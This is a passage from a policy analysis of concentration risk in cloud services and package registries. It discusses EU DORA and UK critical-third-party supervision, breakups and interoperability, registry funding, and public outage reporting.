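| Interoperability rules | Time to recover, for customers who have prepared a second provider | Providers adapt their products, and customers still buy the backup | None for clouds |
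| Breaking up providers or capping their share | Number affected at once | Providers, and customers who lose the savings of scale | None |
| Funding package registries | Chance of failure, and the number who install malware before its removal | Donors now, perhaps heavy commercial users later | None published |
| Public outage reports | Nothing directly, but customers could choose better backups | Providers and the agency that collects the reports | None for clouds |

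The last column isn't evidence that the remedies fail, because supervision of the large cloud providers is new, nobody has broken one up, and big outages are too rare for us to learn much from a year or two of data.

### Supervision in the EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its technology service contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors combined these registers to find the providers the sector depends on most. This addresses the problem that no firm can see how many others use its supplier.

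The first list, published on 18 November 2025, has 19 companies, as HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* notes:

- Cloud and software companies: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and SAP
- IT services companies: Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services
- Telecoms and data-centre companies: Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, InterXion and Orange
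- Financial data and software companies: Bloomberg, FIS and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business

Cloudflare, which had a worldwide outage the day the list was announced, isn't on it. *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that some companies left off the list could meet the criteria. It suggests that supervisors could watch suppliers further up the chain by examining how the listed companies manage their subcontractors.

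Supervisors can demand documents, inspect a provider's premises and recommend changes. If a provider refuses to hand over information or admit inspectors, it faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for at most six months. For a company with €100 billion in annual revenue, that is about €2.7 million a day. A provider that ignores a recommendation doesn't face this penalty, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using its service. They would be reluctant to do so, because forcing a bank off its cloud could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

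The UK has a separate regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise them together. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services in the UK. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine. The law sets no maximum, but the government expects the number to stay small.

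Thomas writes in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that regulators can require designated providers to test severe scenarios, report incidents in stages, assess themselves and undergo reviews by outside experts. They can also direct a provider to act, criticise it publicly and restrict its services to financial firms. Their oversight covers only the specific services that matter to the whole financial system. Financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers, so a bank can't treat its cloud provider's designation as a substitute for a backup.

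Supervising several layers at once can help because regulators can then run tests that no single bank could arrange. For example, Form3 moves payments for banks and runs on several clouds at the same time. Regulators who test both Form3 and the clouds can check whether this setup would keep payments moving if one cloud failed.

Neither regime designates a company mainly for its AI models, though Google and Microsoft supply AI as well as cloud services. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) notes that a parliamentary committee has said specific AI firms may need designation. The theoretical case for designating them is the same as for cloud providers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that no single customer can remove the danger to others, because it comes from the shared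 provider. The paper therefore supports supervising that provider and capping how much of a sector may rely on it. Neither the EU nor the UK has set such a cap.

Microsoft was under both regimes when its email failed in November. The outage is only weak evidence against the regimes, because the UK regime was four months old and its limited scope may not include email. A better test would compare outages of designated services over several years with those of similar services outside the regimes. UK regulators plan to evaluate whether their oversight works, according to Markets Media's *U.K. Financial Regulators to Oversee Critical Third Parties* (2026).

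### Would more competition make outages less harmful?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants more than supervision. Mir compares the loss of a vital online service to a government-ordered internet shutdown, since both can cut people off from information and from each other. EFF's *Tech Monopolies Make Outages Worse* (2026) calls for antitrust enforcement and for interoperability, which means making competing products work together. If customers could move an application or a mailbox to a rival without rebuilding it, fewer people would be stuck when one company failed. After Amazon's outage in October 2025, a letter to the head of the US Federal Trade Commission made a similar argument about "precarious overreliance" on a few clouds, CyberScoop reported.

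The usual reply is that big providers fail less often and repair faults faster because they can afford more engineers and equipment. It is plausible that they fail less often, but nobody seems to have measured this by running the same applications on large and small clouds. Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that most cloud disruptions until then had affected users relatively little, which is harder to say after the outages of 2025. The claim about faster repairs is weaker, because a larger system can leave more to restore. A small company might have needed more than 50 minutes to find Amazon's missing DNS record, but it wouldn't then have had to renew a whole region's lapsed leases.

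Suppose 1,000 firms share one provider that fails on one day in 1,000. A regulator splits it into four companies with 250 customers each, and because they are smaller, each fails twice as often. The average number of firms down on a given day rises from one to two. Outages come nearly three times a year instead of once in nearly three years, but almost every outage stops 250 firms rather than 1,000. The split doubles the average harm if harm is proportional to the number of firms down, but halves it if harm grows with the square of that number.

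The calculation assumes that the four companies fail independently. At first they would all run the software of the company they came from, including its hidden bugs. But they would install new changes separately, which should stop a bad update from reaching all of them at once. Separating Amazon's cloud from its shops would not have this benefit, because the cloud would be as large as before.

Antitrust law may also be the wrong tool. Layton argues in ProMarket that it exists to punish abuse of market power and doesn't require companies to be reliable. Even when a court finds a monopoly, it can refuse to break it up, as happened with Google Search. PYMNTS, which summarises Layton's argument, adds that a breakup would take years and that smaller cloud providers often have weaker technology. Layton suggests treating cloud providers more like telephone companies, with duties to maintain backup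 power and report outages. Such rules could make failures rarer or shorter without making the providers smaller.

Interoperability is the more promising half of EFF's proposal because it doesn't require a breakup, but it works only for customers who use it. DNS has had a common standard for decades, yet researchers found in 2020 that most websites still had no second provider. Cheaper switching hasn't changed much so far either. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, regard the end of data-transfer fees as harmless but ineffective and want lawmakers to tackle big providers' product bundles. A company that gets email, office software and cloud servers in one discounted contract loses part of the discount if it buys any of them elsewhere.

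Customers also need skilled staff to run a second platform. Tech Policy Press's *How better governance can mitigate future digital outages* names BMW, Netflix and Airbus among the companies that use several clouds, and warns that badly managed variety can weaken a system. A dental practice would benefit more from a software supplier that could move between clouds than from having to do so itself.

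### Who pays for the package registries?

Charities run many package registries, which are free to use. In September 2025 the organisations behind PyPI, Maven Central (for Java), crates.io (for Rust) and several others published an appeal for funding. *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* says that a few donors pay most of the cost, while companies' automated builds and security scanners create much of the traffic, and AI is adding more. It proposes that companies pay in proportion to their use, perhaps through paid tiers, while individuals keep free access. npm has a rich owner, GitHub, but its users depend on GitHub's priorities.

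Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, reported in 2024 that 1% of internet addresses used about four fifths of the registry's bandwidth, and that many of them belonged to very large companies. Much of this traffic is avoidable. A company that runs 2,000 builds a day, each downloading 400 packages, makes 800,000 requests a day. With a shared private copy, it might need only a few hundred, for packages it doesn't have yet. The copy protects the company from a registry outage and, by reducing the registry's load, makes an outage slightly less likely for everyone else.

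Charging or limiting heavy users also carries risks. When Docker Hub, a store of ready-to-run software images, limited free downloads in November 2020, some builds failed because many customers of one build platform shared an internet address and together used up its download allowance. A registry that introduces limits should announce them months ahead and tell companies how much they currently download.

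AI companies have begun to help fund package registries. In January 2026, Anthropic pledged $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, mainly for security. Such gifts help, but a registry can't hire permanent staff on money that may stop after two years. Nobody has published evidence that better-funded registries have fewer outages, so the case for funding rests on the work it pays for, such as adding capacity and removing malicious packages at weekends.

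### Counting outages in public

As Gioino notes, no US agency publishes a running count of outages, so people rely on Downdetector and on reports that companies choose to write. Amazon and GitHub have published detailed reports, while Apple said little about its November failure.

The US Federal Communications Commission already requires telephone companies to report any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could deprive users of 900,000 minutes of service in total, for example half an hour for 30,000 people. It keeps the reports confidential. Under the EU's cybersecurity rules, cloud and DNS providers must warn national authorities of serious incidents within 24 hours, but those authorities don't have to publish the reports either. Only officials can learn from unpublished reports, so they don't help customers choose a backup.

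A useful public record would list the start and end of each outage, the share of customers affected, the trigger, the reason it lasted and any outside supplier involved. A team could then look up two providers and see how often both failed for the same reason. Researchers could use it to study whether rushed patching causes more outages.

Companies have reasons to object. Customers may use the reports in lawsuits, which encourages vague wording, and attackers may learn where a system is weak. Regulators could reduce both problems by publishing the basic facts within days and the technical details after the company has fixed the fault. Writing the reports also takes engineers' time, so small providers should be exempt unless many others depend on them. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI had filed such reports on the failures of 3 September, a team choosing a backup would know whether a failure in one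 building had taken down both Claude and Grok.
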